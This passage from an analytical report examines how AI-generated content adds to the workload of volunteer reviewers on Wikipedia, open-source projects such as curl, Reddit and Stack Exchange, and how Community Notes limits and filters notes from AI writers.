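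Only 7% of the articles had invented sources, fewer than expected. In more than two-thirds of the articles, a plausible sentence cited a real and relevant source that didn't contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this problem.

Wiki Education did not report the same check on articles that Pangram had not flagged. People also cite sources carelessly, so some of these errors might have occurred without AI, though ordinary carelessness seems unlikely to affect nearly every cited sentence in an article. The participants were new editors on organised courses, and other editors may use AI differently.

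This kind of error takes much longer to find than vandalism or a dead link. Most of the edits that Wiki Education reverted had looked acceptable on a quick read, and its staff probably spent far more time cleaning up the articles than the writers had spent on them. If an article has 20 citations and each takes 5 minutes to open and compare, a full check takes 100 minutes, and checking all 178 articles takes about 300 hours. Wiki Education could assign paid staff to this work, but most new pages depend on volunteers.

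AI-generated pages can therefore take up a large share of reviewers' time even when they are a modest share of new pages. Suppose a reviewer needs 15 minutes for an ordinary new page and an hour for an AI-generated one. If 20 of 100 pages are AI-generated, those 20 take as long as the other 80, and the total rises from 25 hours to 40. Reviewers who spend only 15 minutes on every page will approve many of the unsupported claims.

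### Errors that never enter the records

Figures for how long Wikipedia takes to remove bad edits leave out the ones that nobody removed, just as those for Community Notes leave out undecided notes. Readers of The Signpost (2009), Wikipedia's community newspaper, discussed a study in which the median time to correct vandalism was about four minutes. The study also found two cases that nobody had corrected, and one reader offered to fix them.

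The definition of vandalism can also hide overload. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, planned to evaluate an automatic reverting tool by measuring how quickly editors removed vandalism. Its *What is the efficiency of Automoderator in countering vandalism on wikis?* proposes to count an edit as vandalism only if a different editor reverts it within 12 hours. Suppose patrollers normally revert 100 bad edits a day within that time but only 70 when they are overworked. Measured vandalism would then fall by 30%, and the median delay might not rise, because the slowest reverts would not be counted.

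*Timely Quality Problem Resolution in Peer Production Systems* (2025) examined 4,473 quality problems on Wikipedia and measured how long editors took to resolve each one after someone had detected it. If an invented claim stood for three years and editors removed it two days after a reader noticed it, it would count as a two-day problem. This is a reasonable way to study clean-up, but it leaves out the time before detection, which depends on whether anyone was checking.

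The records also don't show whether an editor was right to remove a deletion proposal. Wiki Education proposed deleting some of its worst articles because AI had made up their content, and other editors removed several of the proposals. In the records, each removal looks like a volunteer saving a good article from a mistaken reviewer.

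## Pull requests and security reports in open-source projects

Open-source maintainers usually review changes before release, because bad code may reach millions of computers before anyone notices it. A Wikipedia editor, by contrast, can undo a bad edit with one click. Many maintainers are volunteers, though some are paid.

### Why checking takes longer than writing

Someone who has never looked at a project can use an AI coding tool to produce a pull request in minutes. The maintainer then has to read the change, check whether the problem it fixes exists, run the tests and think about what else might break. They also have to decide whether the change is worth adding, because the team will have to maintain the code for years. Lucy Liu, a maintainer in Sydney, told Information Age that review is now the bottleneck, and that maintainers don't have enough time to review contributions of several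 thousand lines.

The gap between the effort of writing a submission and the effort of checking it is even wider for false vulnerability reports. A model can write a detailed description of an attack that doesn't work, and the security team can't dismiss it for its style, because a real flaw could endanger every user. Someone has to trace the code, try to reproduce the attack and check whether the documentation already warns about the behaviour. If the flaw is real, the team must also fix it, find out which versions contain it and publish an advisory.

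Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a program for transferring data over the internet that runs on billions of devices. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), he estimated that each security report took three or four members of curl's seven-person security team 30 minutes to three hours apiece, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. Stenberg works on curl full time, but he noted that his colleagues might have only three hours a week for it, so one false report could use up all the time a colleague had for curl that week.

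### Pull requests that maintainers labelled as slop

Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular and mature GitHub projects for pull requests with terms such as "slop" or "AI spam" in the title or label. After removing 173 false matches, they had 1,786 pull requests, opened in 76 projects between July 2024 and July 2026.

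The number of pull requests rose from 13 in September 2025 to 342 in May 2026, and was almost as high in each of the next two months. Raskin and colleagues acknowledge that some of this growth may come from the spread of the word "slop".

Of the 1,786 pull requests, 1,748 (97.9%) were closed without being merged, half of them within about six and a half hours. Another 11 (0.6%) were merged, and 27 were still open. Maintainers closed 90.0% of the rejected pull requests, bots closed 5.9%, and the submitters closed 4.1%.

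Submitters disclosed the use of AI at the outset in only 13.9% of the pull requests, and in another 1.6% after a maintainer asked. Maintainers therefore had to guess whether AI was used far more often than raters on X, who see a label on AI notes. Two-thirds of the pull requests linked to an issue, an entry in the project's public list of bugs and requests. Some of these submitters had taken over an issue that someone else was already working on, so a link may be weaker evidence than it once was that the submitter knows the project.

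The study's main limit is that it includes only the AI slop that maintainers caught, so it can't show how often they miss it. The low merge rate is also almost true by definition, since maintainers hardly ever merge a change they call slop. The data also leave out slop that maintainers closed without using one of the search terms, so the true number of affected projects is probably higher than 76.

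Closing times are a poor guide to workload, because a pull request that waited six hours may have taken someone a minute to review. Most of these were small, with a median of 37 added or deleted lines. If each took 15 minutes, the 342 from May would have taken about 86 hours across all affected projects. Obvious slop may therefore be a modest part of most maintainers' work, and plausible changes that need an hour of testing may take up more of it. But the load is very uneven. Two projects, the AI library Transformers and the Python library Click, received 42% of the pull requests in the study.

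Raskin and colleagues counted 439 of 1,779 pull requests, about a quarter, that maintainers closed or labelled without giving a reason, although they write that this happened with most of them. Of the 439, 339 came from Transformers and Click, where maintainers gave no reason nearly half the time. In the other projects, the share was about one in ten. The researchers suggest that tired maintainers may stop explaining their decisions, but they also mention policies against replying and discussions in private channels. Two projects are too few to tell these explanations apart.

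In another 117 cases, the maintainer's only reason was that the change looked AI-generated. Some of these judgments may have been wrong. Only 4.1% of all submitters protested, but that is weak evidence that the maintainers were right, because people who are wrongly accused may leave without protesting, as Gilbert saw on AskHistorians.

Afroz and colleagues, cited by Raskin and colleagues, studied pull requests in general across 294 projects. The number of pull requests rose in 2025 and the share that maintainers merged fell, especially for one-time contributors. Submissions may have got worse, or busy maintainers may have become less willing to spend time on strangers' code.

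### What maintainers and contributors report

Maintainers' estimates suggest a much bigger problem than the labelled pull requests do. In October 2026, the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, published a survey of 234 maintainers and contributors. According to Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, respondents estimated that about one in four pull requests was low-quality or AI-generated, and close to one in three in projects with more than 50 contributors.

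These are impressions. The category includes careless work by people as well as good work done with AI, so the survey doesn't show how much of the total was AI slop.

Large projects reported the fastest growth in submissions and the most complaints about slow reviews, even though they have more people to share the work. Their maintainers named burnout as the main concern, while maintainers of smaller projects named code quality. The survey can't show that AI caused this difference, because maintainers of large projects may have been more worn out to begin with. The sample was also small, and only part of it came from large projects.

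Three in four maintainers use AI to help vet submissions, usually to summarise a change or look for errors in its logic. People who use AI say it cuts review time by more than 40%. Even if that is accurate, doubling the number of submissions could increase total review time by up to 20% (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). The savings are also smaller on complex tasks, where reviewers probably need the most help.

Maintainers who rely on AI summaries risk automation bias and will miss whatever the summaries leave out. An AI assistant can also take the place of a second reviewer. Michael Neale, an engineer at the payments company Block, told Information Age that he treats GitHub's AI assistant as a partner he can trust when no one else may be around to approve a change.

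In a Linux Foundation survey, six in ten contributors say they check AI-generated code line by line and test it fully before submitting it, and only about one in five say they never mention that they used AI. Submitters never disclosed AI use in 84.5% of the pull requests that maintainers labelled as slop. The survey's respondents are probably more conscientious than people who send slop, and some may also overstate how much they check.

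### False reports at curl

In April 2019, the curl project began paying for vulnerability reports through HackerOne, a platform that connects security researchers with software projects. By July 2025, curl had paid more than $90,000 for 81 genuine vulnerabilities.

But the team was by then receiving about two reports a week, of which about 20% were AI slop and only 5% described genuine vulnerabilities. Some of the rest probably described ordinary bugs. Others were what Stenberg called "human slop", which was just as poor but not immediately recognisable as AI output, though he often suspected that AI had written it. With one genuine vulnerability in every 20 reports, and 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report, the team spent between 30 and 240 hours for each genuine vulnerability.

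Stenberg considered ending the payments. He expected this to put off people who submitted random AI output in the hope of a reward, but it might also put off skilled researchers. He warned that it might not stop the flood of false reports, because many of the people who sent them seemed to believe they were helping.

The payments stopped on 31 January 2026, as he announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). The team also moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub. In a weekly email, *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, he reported that submissions had fallen but that AI slop had already reached the new inbox. Because the team had made both changes at once, he couldn't tell which had caused the fall.

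The curl project received eight security reports through GitHub in just under a month, one of them genuine, according to *[Daniel's week] February 27, 2026*. Stenberg called the move to GitHub a mistake in *curl security moves again* (2026). The team returned to HackerOne on 1 March but did not bring back the payments.

### When the reports improved

After the return to HackerOne, AI slop almost disappeared, but the number of reports kept growing. By *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, reports were arriving at a little over twice the 2025 rate, and most of the people submitting them had used AI. According to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*, Stenberg put the share of genuine vulnerabilities at 15 to 16%, higher than in 2024, before the flood of AI reports.

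Better AI tools are a more likely explanation for the improvement than the end of the payments, because slop was still arriving in February, after the payments had stopped. When Stenberg asked other maintainers on social media, people from more than twenty projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend. Ending the payments may still have discouraged some people who only wanted the money.

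The improvement did not reduce the team's work. Suppose the team received 100 reports during part of 2025, of which 5 were genuine. At twice that rate, with 15% genuine, it would receive 200 reports in the same amount of time, of which 30 would be genuine. The team would have six times as many vulnerabilities to fix, and the number of other reports would rise from 95 to 170. About 43% of all reports in 2026 described ordinary bugs, so about 86 of those 170 would be useful, and about 84 would lead to no fix.

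Genuine reports also take longer. The team can close a false report as soon as someone shows it is wrong, but a real vulnerability needs a fix, a test, a severity rating and an advisory. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes an article on the same problem, which six authors wrote for the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society. They accept that the quality of AI submissions may improve but point out that a person still has to assess the added volume.

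*26th May 2026* (Willison, 2026) quotes a post by Stenberg saying that more than one report a day was arriving by late May, four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg wrote that he was working more than ever before, and that his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time. If his six colleagues on the security team each had three hours a week, together they could offer 18 hours. Seven reports a week would take 10.5 hours at 1.5 hours each, his lowest estimate from 2025. At 5 hours each, they would take 35 hours, and Stenberg would have to cover the remaining 17.

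The team stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July. Stenberg wrote that everyone felt relieved within days and that they could work on new features again. The break evidently helped, but he wrote this just as it ended, so his account doesn't show how long the effects lasted. The pause also postponed some of the work, and he expected a backlog of reports in August.

In September, the curl team received a report of a flaw that could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. It was curl's first high-severity vulnerability since 2023, and a researcher at the AI company Anthropic had found it with an automated scanner. The team would have missed it if they had ignored AI-assisted reports.

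The same scanner produced a far less valuable batch in November, when Anthropic sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg reported that 41 were real problems, but only five of those were vulnerabilities and the other 36 were ordinary bugs. Three more reports did not describe bugs, and the last was wrong, with a proposed fix that would have created the vulnerability it described. Eleven of the bugs were still unfixed when he wrote. By then, the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, as many as the paid programme had produced in more than six years.

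The team has responded by gradually raising the threshold for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. This resembles the model by Bartolucci and Vivo, in which a longer queue raises the level of risk at which a reviewer checks a draft. But curl's maintainers still assess every report, and they announced the change publicly. The change makes their success rates harder to compare over time, since some reports the team rejected in November might have counted as vulnerabilities in April.

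### Duplicate reports to the Linux security list

In May 2026, Linus Torvalds, the creator of the Linux kernel, wrote that the project's security mailing list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people were using the same AI tools to find and report the same flaws.

A duplicate report can be accurate and still waste the team's time. Suppose ten people report the same flaw and a maintainer needs 15 minutes to read each report and recognise the match. The nine duplicates take 2 hours 15 minutes and probably add very little. A filter that removed only false reports would let all ten through. Reporters often can't tell that someone has already reported a flaw, because projects usually keep security reports private until a fix is ready.

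Torvalds asked people who find bugs with AI to read the documentation and write a fix. This moves some of the work back to the submitter, but maintainers still have to review the fix. Only a few of the fixes in curl's November batch were almost exactly right, and most of the bugs still took human effort to fix.

Overload can also drive away the people who send the best reports. Shubham Shah, an experienced security researcher, said organisations were taking far longer to act on legitimate reports, according to Help Net Security. He said he couldn't see himself continuing to report to certain programmes that fail to distinguish him from people with no track record. He is only one researcher, but if others like him leave, the average quality of reports will fall even if the number of bad ones stays the same.

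### When a company's developers doubled their output

Evidence from paid work seems to show the opposite. In July 2026, He and colleagues reported on 802 developers at a company whose output of pull requests roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that reviewers merged and the share of changes that developers later reverted both stayed flat.

If review had collapsed, more changes would probably have broken something and forced a revert. The flat revert rate is therefore evidence against a sharp rise in serious, obvious failures, but it doesn't show that reviewers were catching as many of the less serious or less obvious problems as before.

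Developers usually revert a change when it causes trouble soon after the merge and is easier to undo than to repair. They fix many other bugs with a new change, which doesn't count as a revert. They also don't revert security flaws they haven't noticed. One memory leak that an AI tool found in curl in 2025 had been in the code for more than a decade. Clumsy design and duplicated code can also make a project harder to maintain for years without causing a revert.

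Suppose developers merge 1,000 changes a month, of which 10 fail immediately and 40 contain a subtle flaw. They revert only the 10 that fail, so the revert rate is 1%. Later they merge 2,000 changes a month, of which 20 fail immediately and 160 contain a subtle flaw. They revert the 20, so the revert rate is still 1%, but the share of merged changes that either fail or contain a subtle flaw has risen from 5% to 9%.

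The flat merge rate is also ambiguous. It could mean that nothing had changed, or that reviewers had become less careful, which would normally raise the rate, while submissions had got worse, which would lower it, and the two effects cancelled out.

Even if the company did maintain the quality of its reviews, volunteers might not be able to. Colleagues know each other, share an understanding of the product and will probably still be there when a change causes problems. A company can also make review part of people's paid work, so that reviewing time grows with output. An open-source project can't require a stranger who sends five pull requests to review five others. The company result is most relevant to established contributors, whom maintainers already know.

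Researchers could test whether quality held up by asking experienced developers to re-examine a random sample of changes merged before and after the increase, without telling them which period each came from. They could also count how often later bug fixes modify lines from each period, allowing the same time for bugs to appear in both. The same tests would work on open-source projects, whose code and history are already public.

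## Interviews and surveys of volunteer moderators

Rating and edit records show what volunteers decided and when, but researchers have to ask volunteers how tired they were, what they were unsure about and why they stopped.

### What Reddit moderators feared from AI content

For *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2025) interviewed 15 Reddit moderators in the summer of 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's launch. Together, the moderators looked after more than 100 forums, the largest with over 32 million subscribers. The researchers sought out forums that restricted AI content, so the interviews can't show how common worries about AI content were across Reddit. At the time, 4% of the forums whose rules they collected had a rule about AI, rising to 20% among the largest 1%.

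Nine moderators said AI content was not good enough. It was dull or evasive, and on AskHistorians it included invented citations that made it look well researched.

Ten moderators objected that their forum existed for people to write to each other, a concern that better models would not remove. On r/WritingPrompts, where people practise writing fiction, even a good story by ChatGPT defeats the purpose. A moderator of r/explainlikeimfive, a forum for simple explanations, wanted people's own words even if the AI's answer was right.

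Eight moderators described malicious uses of AI. Companies posted advertisements disguised as independent research on a cryptocurrency. Automated accounts collected karma, Reddit's reputation points, to look trustworthy later in a political campaign. When bots using ChatGPT attacked AskHistorians, the moderators had to ask Reddit's staff to stop them.

Moderators differed on how serious the problem was. One r/explainlikeimfive moderator said AI content was far from the most common reason for a removal but the most threatening one, while an r/CryptoCurrency moderator said things had calmed down since early 2023. Only three of the 15 said AI had added to their workload. That count is a minimum, because the interviews were loosely structured and some moderators may not have mentioned the extra work. The interviews also predate most of the growth in AI text.

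### How they decided that a text came from AI

The moderators relied on four kinds of clue:

- Twelve looked at the text itself, for example for an argument that repeats one point instead of supporting it.
- Six checked the account, including whether the person's writing had suddenly changed.
- Four noticed when a post didn't sound like the rest of the forum.
- Four used their knowledge of the subject. A moderator of r/museum would be suspicious of a 16th-century French painter whom nobody had heard of.

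Each clue can also point to an innocent person. Newcomers don't yet write like regulars, and people make factual mistakes without using AI. Someone's style may change because they used ChatGPT to translate their own work, which one AskHistorians moderator considered perfectly acceptable. Gilbert writes that people accused of using AI on AskHistorians are often learning English, especially in former Commonwealth countries, or have disabilities. One of the accused was a famous historian who had contributed for years.

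Most of the 15 moderators were confident in their methods and unaware that the methods might be biased. Nobody tested them, and the experiment by Russell and colleagues showed that confidence is poor evidence of skill.

AI detectors were of little help to moderators in 2023. Six moderators pasted suspicious posts into them, but one found that a detector flagged every poem as AI-generated, apparently because poems are short.

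Moderators take longer over each case because they fear accusing someone wrongly. One moderator described watching an account for a while before acting, and another said their team always tries to talk to the person first. Members also accuse each other, and moderators have to deal with the accusation as well as the post. AskHistorians removes all public accusations, according to Gilbert.

Seven moderators told Lloyd and colleagues that AI content had decreased after their forum introduced rules against it. It may have, but they would have had the same impression if people had started hiding it better. A moderator of r/news said the team removed the obvious cases and was probably missing many others.

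### How moderators work through the queue

Reddit's moderation queue collects posts and comments that users have reported or automatic filters have held back. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, 2025) reports a spring 2025 survey of 110 moderators about how they use the queue. The survey covered moderation in general. AI text that nobody reports and no filter catches doesn't reach the queue, so the moderators in Lloyd and colleagues' study who called their members the first line of defence were relying on those members to notice it.

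All but four respondents used the queue, and a little over half of those worked straight through it at least some of the time. Others chose their own order, for conflicting reasons. Some took the newest items first because those discussions were still going on, while one took the oldest first because it seemed fairer. Some started with posts because more people see them, and others with comments because arguments there escalate. One respondent advised new moderators to handle reports from people before reports from machines, but began their own sessions with a list that mixed the two.

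A few moderators cleared the obvious cases before the difficult ones. This shortens the queue quickly and gets simple cases decided even if the moderator has to stop early. But moderators who tire during a session will be judging least well when they reach the cases that need the most judgement. The survey didn't measure accuracy, so it can't show whether this happens.

Some moderators skip items they are unsure about so that a more experienced colleague can review them, but only some of them leave a note to say so. Without a note, the next moderator may skip the item for the same reason, and the items that need the most care wait the longest.

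Moderators' speed varied widely. One respondent said that the queue usually held fewer than 150 items and took under ten minutes to clear, or about 4 seconds an item for a queue of 150. That may be long enough to recognise spam, but not to read a long answer to the end, which an AskHistorians moderator said was necessary with suspected AI text. More than 84% of respondents at least sometimes left the queue to look for context, such as the rest of the conversation, the user's history or a fact they needed to check. A moderator of a book forum, for example, searches the web to check whether a cover is real.

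### Two moderators on the same item

Of the respondents, 74.5% had handled a report at the same time as another moderator, which Bajpai and Chandrasekharan call a collision. Most said collisions were rare, but they were frequent in some large forums with large teams. A respondent from one of these forums said that their team almost always had a backlog, so every duplicated decision wasted time the team couldn't spare.

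If two volunteers each review 75 items in an evening and 15 of the items are the same, they review only 135 different items instead of 150 and lose a tenth of their joint capacity. A team that recruits more people without coordinating them will lose more to this overlap.

Reddit shows when other moderators are active in the queue, but the signal doesn't work well for teams that use different versions of the site. One moderator found it too unreliable to use and usually noticed that someone else had handled the same case when trying to ban a user who was already banned. Others avoid duplicating work by starting from the middle or far end of the queue. Another moderator had built a team across several time zones, which spreads out the work and means somebody is usually awake.

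Collisions can be useful because the team gets an independent second opinion when two people judge the same item without knowing about each other. The moderator whose team spans time zones discusses conflicting decisions with new recruits and sometimes changes their own practice as a result.

### How many unpaid hours

The best-known estimate of the time volunteers spend moderating Reddit as a whole comes from *Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work* (Li, Hecht and Chancellor, 2022). The researchers used private logs of moderators' actions to model how long the work took, and estimated that moderators together worked at least 466 hours a day in 2020. They valued this work at $3.4 million a year, based on typical US pay for similar work.

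The 2025 survey suggests that the true figure is much higher than the log-based estimate of 3,262 hours a week for all of Reddit. Of the survey's 110 respondents, 43 reported spending 1 to 5 hours a week on moderation, 23 reported 6 to 10, 20 reported 11 to 20, and 14 reported more than 20. Even at the low end of each range, these 100 people would work about 680 hours a week, a fifth of the estimate for the whole site.

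A hundred people are very unlikely to do a fifth of the moderation on a site with many thousands of forums. Part of the gap must come from what each method counts. Logs record removals and approvals, but a moderator who reads a long thread and decides to do nothing may leave no trace. The survey also reached unusually active moderators, and people may overestimate their own hours. Moderation may also have grown between 2020 and 2025.

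The work is also very unevenly spread, and the 14 busiest respondents account for about 40% of the 680 hours.

Taposhi, Anwar and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism as Infrastructure*, interviewed 17 of the roughly 30 volunteers who look after a Facebook group that helps Bangladeshi students apply to universities abroad. The group has about 226,900 members. One volunteer said that checking a request to join takes 60 to 90 seconds and that more than a thousand requests are sometimes waiting. Checking a thousand would take 17 to 25 hours. Another said that anyone who looks at a thousand profiles a day can tell a fake immediately. This could be expertise or a habit of checking less, and an interview can't show which.

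The group also decided to block every post by an education agency, even an honest one, because its volunteers didn't have time to work out which agencies were honest.

Two moderators in this group said that the number of questions had fallen over the previous year and a half, since applicants now put the basic ones to chatbots. The remaining questions are mostly about recent personal experience, such as a visa interview. The volunteers welcomed the change, as they have nothing to sell and so don't need to keep demand up. But the remaining questions are probably harder to answer on average, so the volunteers' hours may have fallen by less than the number of questions.

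### Why volunteers leave

*Why do volunteer content moderators quit?* (Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of volunteer moderators on Facebook and Reddit about their reasons for leaving and their psychological distress. It attributes the distress to struggles with other moderators, harmful behaviour by team leaders, and too little time. Taposhi and colleagues summarise the survey as showing that moderators leave mainly because of conflict with one another rather than abusive users.

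A survey like this can't fully separate cause from effect, because someone who is already exhausted may quarrel more and judge colleagues more harshly. If conflict is a major cause of exhaustion, a shorter queue will solve only part of the problem, and recruiting more moderators could make it worse if they disagree about the rules. Overload and conflict may also worsen each other, since a rushed team has less time to talk through its disagreements. A quarrel could then start the loop in which each departure adds to everyone else's load.

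Teenagers named a different main problem, balancing moderation with the rest of their lives. It was the challenge discussed most in the interviews for *It's Great Because It's Ran By Us* (Yoon, Zhang and Seering, 2025), which included 11 moderators aged 13 to 17 on Discord, a group chat platform, and two young adults who mentored moderators of that age. One boy had spent so much time moderating that his grades fell and his family hardly saw him. Another moderator set a fixed limit on their hours to protect their sleep.

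Disturbing content came second. One girl opened a video she expected to be about her community and found gore, and she was one of the few who didn't want to keep moderating long term. Several moderators had also received insults, often based on the stereotype that Discord moderators are fat. Some hid the work from their friends because of that stereotype, and most didn't discuss it with their parents, so they had fewer people to turn to when something upset them.

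Many of the teenagers expected to stop or cut back when they went to university or found a job. A community whose moderators are the same age may therefore lose several of them at once, even if none is burned out.

The Bangladeshi volunteers had stayed for at least five years, although some had worked five or six hours a day in busy weeks and described burnout. They called themselves altruists, and many had once used the group's advice. They felt most strained by the responsibility of keeping information reliable, since a mistake could leave a student without a place or a visa.

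Volunteers may also lose interest when checking leaves them little time for the work they enjoy. Abonizio, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Intelligence Online*, studied 13 communities for Jigsaw, a unit within Google that builds moderation tools. They distinguish *shielding* (removing harmful posts and people) from *shepherding* (coaching members and shaping the community's culture). Many moderators found shepherding the most meaningful part of their role but rarely got to it because shielding took up so much of their time. AI slop adds to the shielding they have to do. Maintainers of large open-source projects, who named burnout as their main concern in the Linux Foundation's survey, may face a similar loss if they spend their time rejecting code instead of writing it.

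### The Stack Exchange strike

Reddit forums can mostly set their own rules on AI. The members of r/CryptoCurrency first allowed its use if people disclosed it, then voted to ban it because many didn't. In 2023, volunteers on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, found that they had less authority to set such rules.

Stack Overflow, the network's site for programmers, had banned answers written with ChatGPT in December 2022. In late May 2023, the company that runs the network told moderators to stop removing answers and suspending users just because a text seemed to come from AI. It feared that moderators were punishing people who had written their own answers, and said that detection tools raised too many false alarms. Moderators feared that volunteers would have to refute, one by one, many answers that looked right but were wrong. Many moderators stopped work on 5 June.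 The strike ended in early August, after negotiations that covered new criteria for acting on suspected AI answers.

Both fears were reasonable, since a stricter standard of evidence means that fewer human answers are wrongly removed but more AI answers are missed. Finding the right balance required knowing how many of the removed answers came from AI, and neither side had a reliable way to find out.

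Data on the site's quality doesn't settle the dispute either. Lloyd and colleagues cite research which found that banning generative AI on Stack Exchange reduced both the number and the quality of questions and answers. This seems to favour the company, but it concerns the effect of the ban, not of moderators ceasing to enforce it. Other research they cite found that ChatGPT's launch reduced visits and questions on these sites and left the remaining questions more complex. Any change in quality during the strike could therefore have come from the shift to chatbots as well as from the strike itself.

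### People who don't answer surveys

Moderators with the least time and energy are the least likely to spend an hour with a researcher. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan invited the moderators of 1,400 forums and heard from 100 forums, about 7%. They stopped early, after a controversy over other researchers who had studied a Reddit community without its consent. Abonizio and colleagues found that moderators were wary of talking to people connected with a technology company, and some participants were too burned out to speculate about how AI might help.

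The teenagers were an even more select group. They had passed an exam and Discord's vetting. The study also required their parents' consent at first, which deterred many who had kept their moderating private. In the Bangladeshi group, all 17 interviewees were men and only one had stepped down. Women had previously moderated the group, but the two the researchers contacted did not reply.

Studies of current moderators tend to understate burnout because burnout makes people quit. Suppose that 40 of 100 moderators are burned out and half of those 40 quit. A survey of the remaining 80 would find that 20 of them, or 25%, are burned out. The drop from 40% to 25% would look like recovery, even though it came entirely from people quitting. Researchers could avoid this error by following a group of new moderators over time, including those who quit.

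Interviews and surveys cannot establish whether tired moderators make worse decisions, even with a perfect sample, because moderators don't know what they missed. A tired moderator may also compensate by leaving hard cases to others, while one who feels fine may approve too much. A direct test would ask moderators how tired they are at several points in a session and have colleagues recheck a random sample of their cases without seeing the original decisions. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan suggest combining surveys with data on how moderators use the queue, but warn that many might find such tracking invasive. The most overworked moderators might also be the most likely to refuse it.

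## Limiting and sorting what reaches the reviewers

When volunteers can't keep up, the quickest way to help is usually to send them less to review. A community can test people before they may submit, cap how much each person sends, keep newcomers out of some areas, or let reviewers reject certain items after a glance. These measures save reviewers' time but burden other people, and few communities have measured how much time they save.

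### An entrance test for AI writers

On Community Notes, raters see nothing from a new AI writer until it has passed three automatic checks on its latest 50 notes, which Miller and colleagues describe:

- At least 95% of the notes must have links that open.
- A classifier must rate at least 98% of the notes as free of harassment and abuse.
- A model called ClaimOpinion scores whether each note addresses the post's claims without adding opinions. At least 30% of the notes must score above the lowest fifth of the notes that X has shown, and no more than 30% may score below the lowest twentieth.

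The test uses none of the raters' time, but it turns away few writers for poor quality. Of the 65 accounts that began it, 13 never submitted 50 notes and only 5 failed the ClaimOpinion check. Another 15 passed but never published anything, and the remaining 32 passed and published. The test may also put off developers who expect to fail, and they wouldn't appear in these figures. A note with a false claim can still pass if its link opens and its tone is neutral.

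### A daily limit that depends on the raters

Once admitted, an AI writer has a daily limit that depends on its *hit rate*:

hit rate = (shown − rejected) / (shown + rejected + undecided)

Suppose X has shown 30 of a writer's recent notes, raters have rejected 8, and 162 are undecided. The hit rate is (30 − 8) / 200, or 11%. Between 10% and 15%, the limit is 50 notes a day plus 30 for each percentage point above 10, so this writer may publish 80. The limit rises faster as the hit rate improves:

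| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 11% | 80 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

Other rules cap daily output to prevent sudden surges. A writer with fewer than 20 notes may publish 10 a day, and an established one may publish up to five times its daily average over the past 30 days. The limit drops to 5 a day if raters rejected at least three of the writer's last five notes that got a verdict, and to 2 if they rejected at least eight of the last ten.

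An AI writer that did only as well as the average person would be limited to about 5 notes a day. Among people's notes that have a verdict or at least ten ratings, X shows 10.4% and raters reject 9.0%. The hit rate is the difference between the two, 1.4%.

The formula gives developers a reason not to submit weak notes, but it doesn't count all the work reviewers do on them. The main version leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, to avoid punishing writers who cover obscure posts. If the writer in the example had another 150 undecided notes with six ratings each, its hit rate would still be 11%, even though reviewers had given those notes 900 ratings.

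The limit also doesn't cap the total load on raters. At 80 notes a day, the example writer adds about 68 notes that X doesn't show. A writer with a hit rate of 20% might have 23% of its notes shown and 3% rejected, so at 500 notes a day it would add 385 that aren't shown. A developer can also run several accounts, as the Community Notes team does. In June 2026 the team's AI writer submitted notes on about 1,430 posts a day, which would take at least three accounts at the maximum limit.

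Miller and colleagues don't compare the system with and without the limit, so it isn't clear how many weak notes it prevents.

### Predicting the raters' verdict

The team's own writer also uses models to predict which notes will succeed, so that raters spend less time on those that won't. Before the writer drafts a note, a model estimates whether the post will ever get a note that X shows. The model uses the post's content, how many people have seen and shared it, and how earlier notes on the same author's posts fared.

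In June, this model skipped 83% of the roughly 683,000 posts in the largest list. The full list contained 73.4% of all posts on which X showed a note by a person, and the posts the model kept contained 55.8%. The model therefore skipped only about a quarter of the listed posts where a human note succeeded. Skipping posts saves raters a lot of work, but readers of the misleading posts it skipped get no note unless a person writes one. The model also skips posts with too few views to attract ten ratings, so a false claim with a small audience is unlikely to get an AI note from this writer.

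After publication, a second model checks the ratings every minute and deletes notes it predicts will fail. It bases its prediction on how many people rated the note favourably or unfavourably, what reasons they gave and which viewpoints they tend to hold. It usually waits for five ratings but can delete a note after three if its confidence is very high. Raters no longer see a deleted note, but it still counts in the writer's hit rate.

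Of the ratings given to this writer's notes, 29% went to notes that X ended up showing, compared with 17% for notes by the most successful human writers. Other parts of the system may also have contributed to this difference.

Some of the deleted notes might have succeeded, because later raters sometimes disagree with early ones. Nobody can find out whether a note would have succeeded after it is deleted. The team could test this by keeping a random tenth of the notes that the model marks for deletion and counting how many of them X later shows.

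The model that skips posts could reinforce its own mistakes. It learns from which posts got a note that was shown, whoever wrote the note. If the AI writer stops covering local elections, fewer posts about them will get notes, and the next version of the model may learn to skip more of them. Notes by people and other AI writers limit this effect but won't remove it if those writers also cover the topic less.

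Even if the writer predicted the raters' verdicts perfectly, it would delete accurate notes that they dislike and keep false ones that they like. Another of its filters compares each draft with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures. If raters had wrongly rejected several notes about a new drug, this filter might block later ones with better evidence. People still decide which notes X shows, as Li and colleagues proposed, but they can't approve a note that a model has already withdrawn.

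### Wikipedia's trial with new accounts

The English Wikipedia tried a blunter limit from 14 September 2017 to 14 March 2018. Only accounts that were at least four days old and had made ten edits could create articles directly. Everyone else had to submit a draft to other volunteers, the Articles for Creation reviewers. Wikipedia's editors had asked for such a trial in 2011, but the Wikimedia Foundation refused until 2017. More than 14,000 articles were waiting for new-page patrollers when the trial began, according to Warncke-Wang's *Post-trial Research Report* (2018).

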